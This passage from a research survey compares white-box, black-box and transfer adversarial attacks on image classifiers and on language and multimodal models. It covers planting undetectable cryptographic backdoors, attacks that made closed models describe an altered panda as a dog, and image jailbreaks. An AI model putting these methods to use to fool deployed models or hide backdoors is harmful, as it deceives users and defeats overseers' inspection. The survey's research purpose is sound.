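| Digit network, 55,050 parameters (Shen and colleagues) | Raw outputs | Fully connected ReLU layers | 8.4–13.6 million |
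| Small convolutional network (Liu, Ma and colleagues) | Raw outputs | Convolutional layers, then fully connected ones | 1.5 million |

These networks are tiny by current standards. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and large language models have billions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple architectures. It concludes that the attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which compute with 16-bit numbers. Rounding at that precision can hide the small differences in output that the method measures.

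Extraction also wastes queries if the attacker only wants to alter a few pictures. SignHunter fooled a simple MNIST network with an average of 12 queries per digit. At that rate, the roughly 3 million queries needed to extract the 100,480-parameter network would be enough to attack about 250,000 digits. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries, the extraction would cost about $1,500, compared with 40 cents for an 800-query substitute.

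### What queries cannot find

Extraction works because ordinary networks spread the effect of their weights over all inputs, so an attacker can find nearly any crease by walking along a line. A developer who wants to hide something in a network can avoid this. For example, they could add a small circuit to an image classifier that reads the last binary digit of 128 chosen pixel values and changes the answer if the digits match a secret pattern. Inserting the pattern into a picture changes each value by at most one brightness level. A query with random pixels has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of triggering the circuit. Even an attacker who knew which pixels to try would need more than $10^{21}$ years on average at a billion queries a second, but one who could read the circuit would find the pattern immediately.

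The entropy bound for this classifier is only about 127 queries. That figure applies if each answer halves the number of remaining possibilities, but a wrong guess at a password rules out just one. Enough queries would eventually reveal the pattern, but no real attacker can send that many.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature. A dishonest developer builds the check into the network, which reads a message and a signature from fine details of the input and changes its answer if the signature is valid. The holder of the secret key can then flip the answer for any input with a slight change. Even with query access to both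 the clean and the altered network, nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the two differ.

An attacker with this network's weights could see the signature-checking circuit and would know that a backdoor exists, but couldn't use it, because the network contains only the public key. The password backdoor, by contrast, can be fully recovered from the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor whose presence is hidden even from someone with the weights. It applies to a restricted kind of network, whose first layer has random weights that training doesn't change. The developer draws those weights from a subtly different distribution, and under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, no efficient inspection of the weights and the training data can detect the difference.

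A program's code can reveal more than its behaviour, even when its owner does everything possible to scramble it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved that no method can rewrite every program so that its code is no more useful than the ability to run it. Their proof uses two programs. Program C returns a secret value β when its input is a secret value α, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has code for C can give it to D and get a 1, however scrambled the code is, because D only runs it. Someone who can only query the two programs gets zeros from C, has no code for C to give to D, and can't write a program that passes without knowing α and β, so they can't tell C from a program that always returns zero.

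A large enough neural network can compute anything such a program computes, so the proof rules out a general method for making a network's weights no more useful to an attacker than its answers. But the programs in the proof are contrived, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything like them. The proof leaves open how much an attacker could learn from the weights of an ordinary image classifier beyond what a feasible number of queries would reveal.

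## How do the kinds of attack compare on the same image classifiers?

An attacker who has the weights can also do everything a weaker attacker can, including querying their own copy of the target without limit and building adversarial examples on other networks. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best possible black-box one. Experiments that measure the gap compare particular attacks, and a particular white-box attack may use the weights badly. A fair measurement needs the same target, images and ε for every attack, and gradient attacks that work without a specialist tuning them to each network.

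### Four attacks in one test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built such a test, called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and the target loses a picture if any of the four finds an adversarial example. Three of them follow gradients:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps of PGD and adjusts the step size itself. The steps start at 2ε. At set checkpoints the attack halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the best picture it has found.
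2. Auto-PGD with a ratio loss does the same with a different measure of error, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the right label and each of those nine wrong ones. It treats the boundary as flat near the current picture and uses the gradients of the scores to work out where it lies.
4. Square Attack, the random search described earlier, gets one run of 5,000 queries and uses only the scores.

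*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, uses it to rank entries. AutoAttack is useful for comparing kinds of attack because one of its four attacks does not need the network's weights.

Croce and Hein tested 49 defended networks from recent papers. The table shows the accuracy of six adversarially trained ones under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The attacks in the first four rows and the last had a limit on the change to each pixel, and those in the fifth had a limit on the overall length of the change.

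| Target and ε | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data, 8/255 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 59.2% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 28.7% | 34.3% | 28.4% |
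| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 90.8% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 80.9% | 69.2% |
| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues, 0.3 | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On the first network, the strongest gradient attack made the network mislabel 49% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Square, which doesn't use the network's weights, did this for 39%, or about 80% as many. That ratio was 76% and 81% on the next two networks, but only 46% on ImageNet.

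Part of the reason may be the number of queries relative to the size of the picture. A budget of 5,000 queries allows more than one for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR picture, but only one for about every 30 of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Square's share was also 46% on the CIFAR-10 network with a cap on length.

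In Głuch and Urbanke's theory, the black-box attacker's goal is to do half the damage of a white-box attack. The Square attack reached that goal on the three CIFAR networks when the change to each pixel was capped, and just missed it on ImageNet. Square had an easier task than the attacker in the theory, though, because it could make 5,000 new queries for each picture.

The gradient attacks also needed less computation. On the first network, 100 steps of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than 5,000 queries did. Against ordinary networks, both kinds of attack succeed almost every time, as the earlier results for Square showed, so they differ only in how much computation they need.

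### When the gradient misleads

Square did better than all three gradient attacks on the MNIST network in the last row. The same happened on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, with a tie on the ninth. It also happened on one CIFAR-10 network, where Square reduced accuracy to 20.4% and the best gradient attack reduced it to 32.3%. The gradient attacks made poor use of the weights, as in Papernot and colleagues' test of FGSM against a substitute.

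The usual cause is gradient masking, which the toy classifier can illustrate. Multiplying all its weights by 20 changes none of its answers, and the decision boundary is still only 0.02 per pixel from the cat picture. But the picture's score rises from 2 to 40, and $1/(1+e^{-40})$ is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss at each pixel is the pixel's weight times $(p-1)$, where $p$ is this probability, so every entry is zero. With no sign to use, FGSM leaves the picture unchanged.

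The classifier looks perfectly robust to that attack, though it is no harder to fool than before. An attacker who sees the score notices that changing one pixel by 0.03 moves it by 0.006. An attacker who sees only labels finds the boundary exactly where it used to be. (If the target returned only the rounded probability, the score-based attacker would learn nothing near the original picture either.)

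One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the test had this defect. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only lowered it to 79.7%. Croce and Hein found that nearly all the entries of its gradient were zero, and that dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. Their ratio loss avoids the problem:

$$-\,\frac{s_c-s_w}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of the correct label, $s_w$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8, and it stays −3/8 when every score is multiplied by 20. Auto-PGD with this loss reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 41.2%, and Square reduced it to 48.0%.

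Large scores are only one cause. A network can also be flat around each training picture and steep farther away, contain a step with no gradient, or give randomized outputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described many such cases in 2018 as "obfuscated gradients", and Andriushchenko and colleagues trace many failed defences to them. Square doesn't use gradients, and it changes a whole square of pixels at once, so it can cross a flat region in one move.

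Black-box attacks that estimate the gradient don't have this advantage. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several attacks on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes with a cap on each pixel. The tests instead capped the overall length of the change. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Length 2.0 | Length 2.5 | Length 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
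| PGD, one start (white-box) | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts (white-box) | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits (scores) | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SignHunter (scores) | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square (scores) | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The bandit attack did about as badly as PGD with many starts. SignHunter failed for a different reason. It changes every pixel by the same amount, and an L2 length of 2.5 spread over 784 pixels allows only about 0.09 for each. The network had learned to resist changes of 0.3 per pixel, so changes this small had little effect. To fool it within that length, an attack has to concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

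Square also showed that two defences that discourage a network from giving large or widely differing scores were weak. On an MNIST network that used one of them, logit squeezing, one run of PGD reduced accuracy only to 70.6%, which would have made the network look fairly robust. Running PGD 10,000 times reduced accuracy to 5.0%, and a single run of Square reduced it to 2.6%.

One MNIST network has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% on the test digits under any attack within ε = 0.3. Its accuracy without an attack is 98.38%, so no such attack can lower it by more than 5.06 points. Square, which searches without using the weights, lowered it by 4.41 points, close to that limit, while the best gradient attack in AutoAttack lowered it by 3.50.

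Square, which uses no gradients, beat the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD on 16 of the 49 networks. On 17 networks it also pushed accuracy below the figure the developers had published, even though they had the weights and usually tested with PGD. Most of this advantage disappears when Auto-PGD uses the ratio loss. That version was always less than 12 points behind the best attack on a network, while Square was once 70 points behind.

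Randomised defences show how badly Square can do. One ensemble of networks with random components labelled 82.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Auto-PGD took it down to 48.8% by averaging 20 gradients at each step. Square, which averaged 20 answers for each change it tried, only got it down to 78.6%. An average of 20 noisy gradients still contains information about every pixel, while an average of 20 noisy scores says only whether one particular change helped. (Square also had only 1,000 steps in this test, to save time.)

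### Every kind of attack on the same targets

AutoAttack leaves out transfer, label-only and hybrid attacks, which combine a surrogate with queries. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 4/255 and no particular wrong label as the goal. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. Four of their attacks are new here:

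- SignFlip sees only labels. It keeps a change that already fools the target, shrinks it, and flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries.
- LGV trains an ordinary surrogate for a few more rounds in large steps, saves 40 versions of its weights along the way, and builds the adversarial example on those.
- BASES attacks a weighted combination of ten surrogates and uses the target's answers to adjust the weights, with about 20 queries per picture.
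- TREMBA first trains a generator of adversarial changes on four surrogates. It then searches the generator's small set of input values with NES, using up to about 4,000 queries.

The table shows success rates. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 uses a defence from 2020, and Swin-L, a large transformer, was the top entry on the leaderboard at the time.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
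|---|---|---|---|
| White-box: AutoAttack | 96% or more | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Score-based: Square, 1,000 queries | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Label-only: SignFlip, 1,000 queries | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Transfer: PGD with momentum | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Transfer: LGV | 90.1% | 1.3–2.9% | 1.0% |
| Hybrid: BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Hybrid: TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

Three entries in the first column need caveats. RobustBlack has no white-box result for the ordinary ResNet-50, so the 96% comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Their OPS attack fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on 96.4% of the time at the same ε, and a full AutoAttack would probably have done better. For Square, Djilani and colleagues report a success rate above 40% at this ε. They also report 79%, but it's unclear whether that is for ε = 4/255 or 16/255. SignFlip was one of two attacks that didn't exceed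 40%.

On the ordinary target, the attacks that used surrogates did nearly as well as the white-box attack, which used the target's weights. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the surrogate attacks almost stopped working. Square became the strongest black-box attack by a wide margin, but it did only 37% as much damage as the white-box attack. Surrogates provide prior knowledge about ordinary networks, which helps a great deal against an ordinary target and very little against other targets. The target's answers to queries are useful in both cases because they give information about the target itself.

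Djilani and colleagues illustrate the collapse of transfer attacks with LGV, whose success rate fell from 87.39% against an ordinary ResNet-50 to 2.17% against the 2020 defence, an adversarially trained ResNet-18. These are different architectures, but the comparison in the table uses a ResNet-50 on both sides and shows a similar collapse.

A larger budget helps only somewhat. With ε = 16/255, LGV succeeded on 15.2% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and TREMBA succeeded on 32.7%. Doubling TREMBA's queries raised its rate to 37.8%.

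Networks that resist AutoAttack generally resist black-box attacks too. The one exception is a RobustBench entry that mixes the answers of an adversarially trained network with those of an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded on it 25.5% of the time, the lowest rate among the nine defended networks and slightly below Swin-L's. But PGD with momentum succeeded on it 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% on Swin-L, and BASES succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.3%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network makes the mixture more vulnerable because it resembles the ordinary surrogates.

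### Matching the surrogate to the defence

If ordinary surrogates fail against a defended target because they don't resemble it, an attacker could use defended surrogates instead. Djilani and colleagues tried this with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2, a wide convolutional network, and added an adversarially trained Swin-B for attacks that need an ensemble.

| Attack | Swin-L, ordinary surrogates | Swin-L, robust surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates |
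|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 0.5% | 8.9% | 51.6% | 16.0% |
| LGV | 1.1% | 1.6% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
| TREMBA | 1.3% | 4.4% | 89.6% | 67.5% |
| BASES | 1.26% | 12.55% | 81.1% | 17.9% |

Against Swin-L, PGD with momentum and a robust surrogate did slightly better than Square with 1,000 queries, without querying the target at all. Knowing that the target was adversarially trained therefore helped about as much as 1,000 queries. BASES did better and reached almost half of AutoAttack's success rate. But the same research group had trained Swin-B and Swin-L in the same way, and the two networks differ mainly in size. An attacker would rarely have a surrogate that similar to the target, so 12.55% is probably close to the highest success rate this attack can reach against such a target.

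Djilani and colleagues found that LGV gained almost nothing because its extra training in large steps destroys the surrogate's robustness. They ran AutoAttack on ten of the resulting versions, and it succeeded on every picture. The surrogate had become an ordinary network again, which also explains why attacks made on it still transferred so well to the ordinary ResNet-50.

Robust surrogates lowered attack success against the ordinary target by 35 points on average. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, also found that transfer works better when the surrogate and the target have the same kind of training. Awad and colleagues and Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that robust surrogates transfer better to ordinary networks, but their experiments used ε = 16/255, four times the budget here. An attack on a robust surrogate has to alter sturdier patterns, and at 4/255 it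 may not be able to alter them enough to fool any network.

### Unequal comparisons

The ranking in these experiments also depends on how much work researchers have put into each kind of attack. Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. Dozens of attacks assume that the target returns a score for every label. Only one was designed for a target that returns scores for just the few most likely labels, although many commercial services work that way.

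To test how much this neglect matters, Suya and colleagues adapted Square to a target that returns only its top label and that label's score. The attack had 100,000 queries to make the target return a particular wrong label. It clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting, a version of NES, but mostly lost to SignFlip, which ignored the score and used only the label. As with gradient masking, the attack with more information did worse, but in both cases the attacker could have ignored the extra information and run the better attack.

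Suya and colleagues also found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had fewer resources. In one case, they gave the older attack surrogates too, and the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

Comparisons of transfer attacks have a similar problem with computing time. Researchers usually compare them after the same number of steps, but a step of one attack can take far more computation than a step of another. In RobustBlack, ten steps of PGD with random resizing and padding run the surrogate 10 times, while ten steps of VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from around the current picture, run it 60 times. After ten steps at ε = 16/255, they fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 94.6% and 94.8% of the time. With 50 steps, which still take less computation than VMI-FGSM's ten, the resizing attack reached 99.2%. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks by what they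 achieve in a given time, which is what would matter to a real attacker.

### Why tuning an ensemble with queries adds little

Suya and colleagues divide hybrid attacks into two types. One uses surrogates to guide a search on the target by supplying a starting image or promising directions. The other uses the target's outputs to improve the surrogates by retraining or, as in BASES, reweighting them.

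In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested ensemble attacks that had been reported to have high success with only a few queries. They used 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which varied the choice of surrogates and included robust targets. They compared each attack with simple baselines that never query the target to refine the attack, and found that refining with queries brought little or no benefit. Many of the attacks also did poorly when the surrogates were less well matched to the target than in the papers that introduced them.

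Pure query attacks succeed without a surrogate, but they differ from attacks that use an ensemble of surrogates in what the queries can change. Brau and colleagues describe the ensemble attacks as having two parts. One computes an adversarial example on the surrogates for given ensemble settings, and the other uses the target's answers to adjust those settings, so the answers never change the pixels directly.

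The toy classifier shows how tight this restriction is. Suppose the attacker gives each of three surrogates a positive weight and moves every pixel according to the sign of the weighted sum. If one weight is larger than the other two combined, that surrogate determines which way every pixel moves. Otherwise, the majority does. Apart from ties, the weights can therefore produce only four images, and queries can only help the attacker pick the best of them.

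In the earlier example with independent errors, the majority vote already flipped the answer, so using queries to tune the weights would have added nothing. If all three surrogates are wrong about the same 20% of the pixels, the four pictures are identical and all fail, so queries add nothing there either.

The attacker can instead use the queries to test individual pixels, starting from the score of 0.2 reached with the surrogates. Reversing a pixel that moved the wrong way lowers the score by 0.0006, so 334 corrections bring it below zero. About one pixel in five moved the wrong way and each test takes one query, so the attacker needs roughly 1,670 queries. Without the surrogates, the pixel-by-pixel attack needed 6,668.

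Real ensembles have more members and their attacks take many steps, so they can reach more than four pictures. But the results in RobustBlack follow the same pattern. TREMBA searches only among changes that its generator learned from ordinary surrogates. With up to 16,000 queries, four times its usual number, it fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 5.2% of pictures, while Square fooled the same model on 16.1% with 1,000. Feedback from the target didn't help TREMBA much because its search excluded the changes that would have worked.

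Xu and colleagues' label-only attack tested random directions as well as the surrogates' gradients, so the surrogates could guide the search without limiting it.

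## How much do internals help in attacking language models?

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients just as on an image classifier, but they are less useful on text because the attacker can't change a word by a small amount.

### Words have no small steps

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and computes everything else from those lists. The attacker can therefore calculate how the loss changes with each number in an embedding. But a small step in the best direction almost always gives a list that belongs to no token, so the attacker can't produce it by typing text.

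This problem barely exists with images, because neighbouring brightness levels are close together. In the toy classifier, FGSM with ε = 0.03 changes each pixel by 7.65 levels out of 255. If the attacker rounds this down to 7, the score falls by 2.75 instead of 3, which is still enough to turn "cat" into "dog".

Rounding to the nearest token does much more damage. To estimate the effect of replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$, the attacker can use

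$$L(e')-L(e)\ \approx\ \nabla_e L\cdot(e'-e)$$

which is accurate only if $e'$ is close to $e$. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current word is at 0, and the loss at position $z$ is $z - z^2$. The slope at 0 is 1, so moving to 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.09, but there is no word at 0.1. The only other words are at 0.5 and 1.5. The formula puts the gain at 0.5 for the nearer word and 1.5 for the farther one, so the attacker picks the farther one. The loss actually falls by 0.75. The nearer word would have raised it by 0.25.

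An attacker with the weights can reduce such mistakes by using the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then running the model on each. The testing doesn't require the internals, because someone who can query the target for scores can also test replacements, and could take them from a list of synonyms.

Text also gives the attacker fewer places to make changes. FGSM beat random noise in the toy classifier because 10,000 tiny changes added up, but a short sentence has perhaps twenty tokens, and a reader can see every substitution. Text has no natural ε either, so researchers have to count the changed words or judge whether the meaning survived. Success rates on text and on images therefore aren't directly comparable.

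Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, judged gradient methods on text still unreliable and people the most effective attackers.

### Reading network traffic

Numbers are the part of a text most like the pixels of an image, because an attacker can often make them slightly larger or smaller. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, used this to attack seven language models that read a short description of a network connection, including its duration and the bytes sent, and classify it as normal or as a type of intrusion. The attacker could change only the features that the sender controls (14 to 27, depending on the dataset), each by at most a fraction ε of its range.

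Li computed the attack without querying the language models. Li trained a surrogate on public data for the same task, computed the changes on it with a version of PGD, wrote the altered numbers into the description and gave the description to the target. The main surrogate was a set of boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of numbers. Li kept the 27 combinations of model and dataset in which the model classified reasonably well without an attack. The attack's average success rate ranged from 28.6% on the oldest of the five datasets, from 1999, to 69.1% on one from 2018.

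Li then repeated part of the experiment with a small neural network and a logistic regression as surrogates. The table shows success rates for four of the eight combinations tested and the average for all eight.

| Dataset and target | Boosted trees | Small neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, Qwen3-14B | 30.3% | 25.7% | 42.2% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 77.4% | 82.1% |
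| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 49.9% | 40.4% |
| UNSW-NB15, Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 39.6% | 34.3% |
| Average of eight | 50.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |

Logistic regression did as well as the boosted trees on average, though the best surrogate varied from row to row. Such a simple model does not resemble a language model internally, so this result may mean that an attacker only needs to know which features matter for the task.

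Li's control experiment suggests that even this contributed little. On RT-IoT2022, changes computed on the boosted trees fooled Llama 3 8B 60.7% of the time. Random changes within the same ε, which require no model, fooled it 45.2% of the time, about three quarters as often. When Li wrote the same features in a different text format, JSON, random changes did slightly better than the computed ones.

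The other results also look more like general fragility than a weakness the targets share with the surrogate. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.5 on RT-IoT2022 increased the average success rate on language models only from 46.6% to 58.3%. The boosted-tree surrogate agreed with the language models on 25% to 68% of inputs and with LightGBM, another tree-based classifier, on at least 85%, so LightGBM should have been easier to fool if resemblance to the surrogate drove success. On RT-IoT2022, the attack fooled LightGBM 7.5% of the time and the language models 54.0% of the time, although LightGBM was easier to fool on a dataset from 2021.

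Some of the fragility may arise because Li's attack could turn whole numbers, such as packet counts, into decimals, which no real connection would have. On NSL-KDD, rounding these values back to whole numbers cut the success rate by 22% to 26% when ε was 0.15 or more, and by much less when ε was smaller.

Li's experiment shows that an attacker can often succeed without the language models' internals or any feedback. It can't show how much the internals would have added, because Li ran no attack that used the models' own weights.

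### Pictures that closed models misdescribe

Models that accept both pictures and text usually have an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model to use. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights private, but anyone can download CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with their captions. An attacker can therefore alter one picture, such as a panda, slightly until CLIP's output for it resembles the output for another, such as a dog. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a panda picture, altered in this general way using surrogate models, that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described as a dog.

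Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how often transfer attacks on closed multimodal models succeed. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures, ε = 16/255, three CLIP encoders as surrogates and 300 steps with momentum. Their attack also smooths each gradient before using it, because they expected its finest detail to be mostly specific to the surrogate. They asked the closed model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture, and had GPT-4o rate how similar the descriptions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

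The table compares their attack with two earlier ones that they ran on the same pictures.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (2025) | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| The same, with the target's reasoning mode on | 46.1% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
| The same, with one encoder as surrogate | 6% | 23% | 14% |

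Letting the target reason before answering made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception, and more reasoning can't recover information the encoder has already lost. The choice of surrogates mattered much more, and the attack mostly failed when the surrogate was a single encoder.

These rates are far higher than those for targeted transfer between image classifiers, where the best attack that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried produced the chosen label 11.7% of the time at the same ε. The looser test probably explains part of the difference, since a description only has to resemble the one for the target picture, while a classifier has to pick one label out of 1,000. The budget is also large, and Yuan and colleagues found that success depends on it.

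*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack and claimed in its full title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A year later, Yuan and colleagues found that it succeeded on GPT-5.4 less than a quarter of the time. Newer models may be harder to fool with the same surrogates, but the tests also differed in other ways. Nie, Zhang and colleagues also ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) and got 29.1%, about six points more than Yuan and colleagues.

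Attackers have since caught up without learning anything about the new targets. Nie and colleagues used the same three encoders for every attack they compared. On ten leading commercial models, M-Attack succeeded 36.2% of the time on average, and their own attack 77.1%. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) also used only downloadable encoders, and reported that their attack consistently beat earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

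Nie and colleagues improved on earlier attacks, which matched only the encoder's final output, by using more of the surrogates' internals. They compared which of 1,000 captioned pictures each layer of different encoders represents as similar. Some of the layers shortly before the last resembled the corresponding layers of two open target models more closely than the last layers did. Their attack matches several late layers at once. They couldn't check whether closed models' encoders have the same resemblance, but the success rates suggest that they do.

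The attacks work on other tasks too. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions using ALBEF, an open model, and asked three open models whether each pair matched. Three earlier attacks succeeded 50% to 91% of the time. The low end of that range means little, because a model that guessed at random would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

### Why other altered pictures do not transfer

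Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had much less success with a different goal. They looked for images that would change how a model answers many different written requests, and computed each one using the whole model, including the language model. In tests on more than 40 open models, the images always worked on the models they were made on, in fewer than 500 gradient steps, but hardly ever on any other. Using eight models as surrogates at once didn't help, nor did choosing a target with the same image encoder or the same language model as the surrogate.

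The attack transferred only between near copies. Schaeffer and colleagues took models with the same parts and starting weights and trained some on additional data. A picture made to attack one of these models scored about 88% on it and between 40% and 60% on the others, compared with about 15% without the attack. A picture made using eight such models as surrogates worked almost as well on most of the targets as on the surrogates.

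The exception was a model that differed only in the order of training. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. The connector is a small network that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Pictures made on the other models had no effect on this model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way a picture's information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

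*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose one network computes two internal values, $a$ and $b$, and returns $3a-b$. Another stores the same values in the opposite order, with its weights swapped to match, so it also returns $3a-b$. Any change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first stored value in each network, the first network's output rises by 3 and the second's falls by 1.

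Gupta and colleagues prove the general case for two networks that compute the same function but whose internal values differ by a random rotation. If an attacker finds the most damaging internal change for one network and applies it to the other, the size of the effect is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, where $H$ is the number of internal values. With 4,096 values, that is about 1%. The change is also as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

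They also tested ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in random factors such as their starting weights. Changes to the pictures transferred almost perfectly between networks, while changes to internal layers mostly didn't. The budgets were very large, with the smallest at ε = 0.25. They argue that a picture given to a language model works like a change to its internals, because the encoder feeds its output straight into the language model.

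That can't be the whole explanation, since altered pictures do mislead closed models. Gupta and colleagues allow for transfer when two models' internal values line up, which probably explains why the two results differ. An attack that makes CLIP's output for a panda resemble its output for a dog imitates something every model has learned to handle, because all were trained on ordinary pictures of dogs. Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures had no such constraint, so they could exploit any quirk in how one connector and one language model respond, and another model needn't have the same quirk.

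Schaeffer and colleagues also point to how much freedom the attacker has. There are about $10^{104}$ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, but about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible colour pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. With so many pictures to choose from, the attacker can easily find one that works on eight models and no others. The freedom that makes gradients so effective on pictures may therefore make the resulting attacks less likely to transfer.

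Some of the difference may reflect how good the attacks were. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a more sophisticated method might have transferred. Yuan and colleagues also ran four older attacks on the six closed models in their main test. None succeeded more than 1% of the time, so judged by those attacks alone, closed models would have looked immune to altered pictures.

Matching the encoders still matters when the attacker only wants a wrong answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues changed only the image encoder, keeping the connector and language model fixed, and asked questions about the pictures. Adversarial examples made on ordinary CLIP transferred weakly to adversarially trained versions.

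### Unequal effort

Schaeffer and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of internals. The same attack image nearly always worked on a model whose weights the attacker had used to make it, and almost never on a different model. But the attacker without the weights could not query the target to adapt the image, so the gap shows only how much internals help compared with having no feedback.

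Yuan, Nie and Jia and their colleagues couldn't run a white-box attack on closed models such as GPT-5.4 or Claude, because only the developers have the weights. Without that comparison, a success rate of 77% could be close to the best possible or well short of it. Text attacks are also hard to compare with each other, because writing them by hand takes hours of thought while automated methods take computing time, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

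A fair comparison would give every attacker the same goal, targets and amount of work, and change only what they can see. Few experiments on language models come close to this, though one did let the attacker see GPT-2's activations. Outside auditors would need such a comparison to decide whether to ask a company for its weights or for more queries.

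## Does seeing an opponent's internal state help to beat it?

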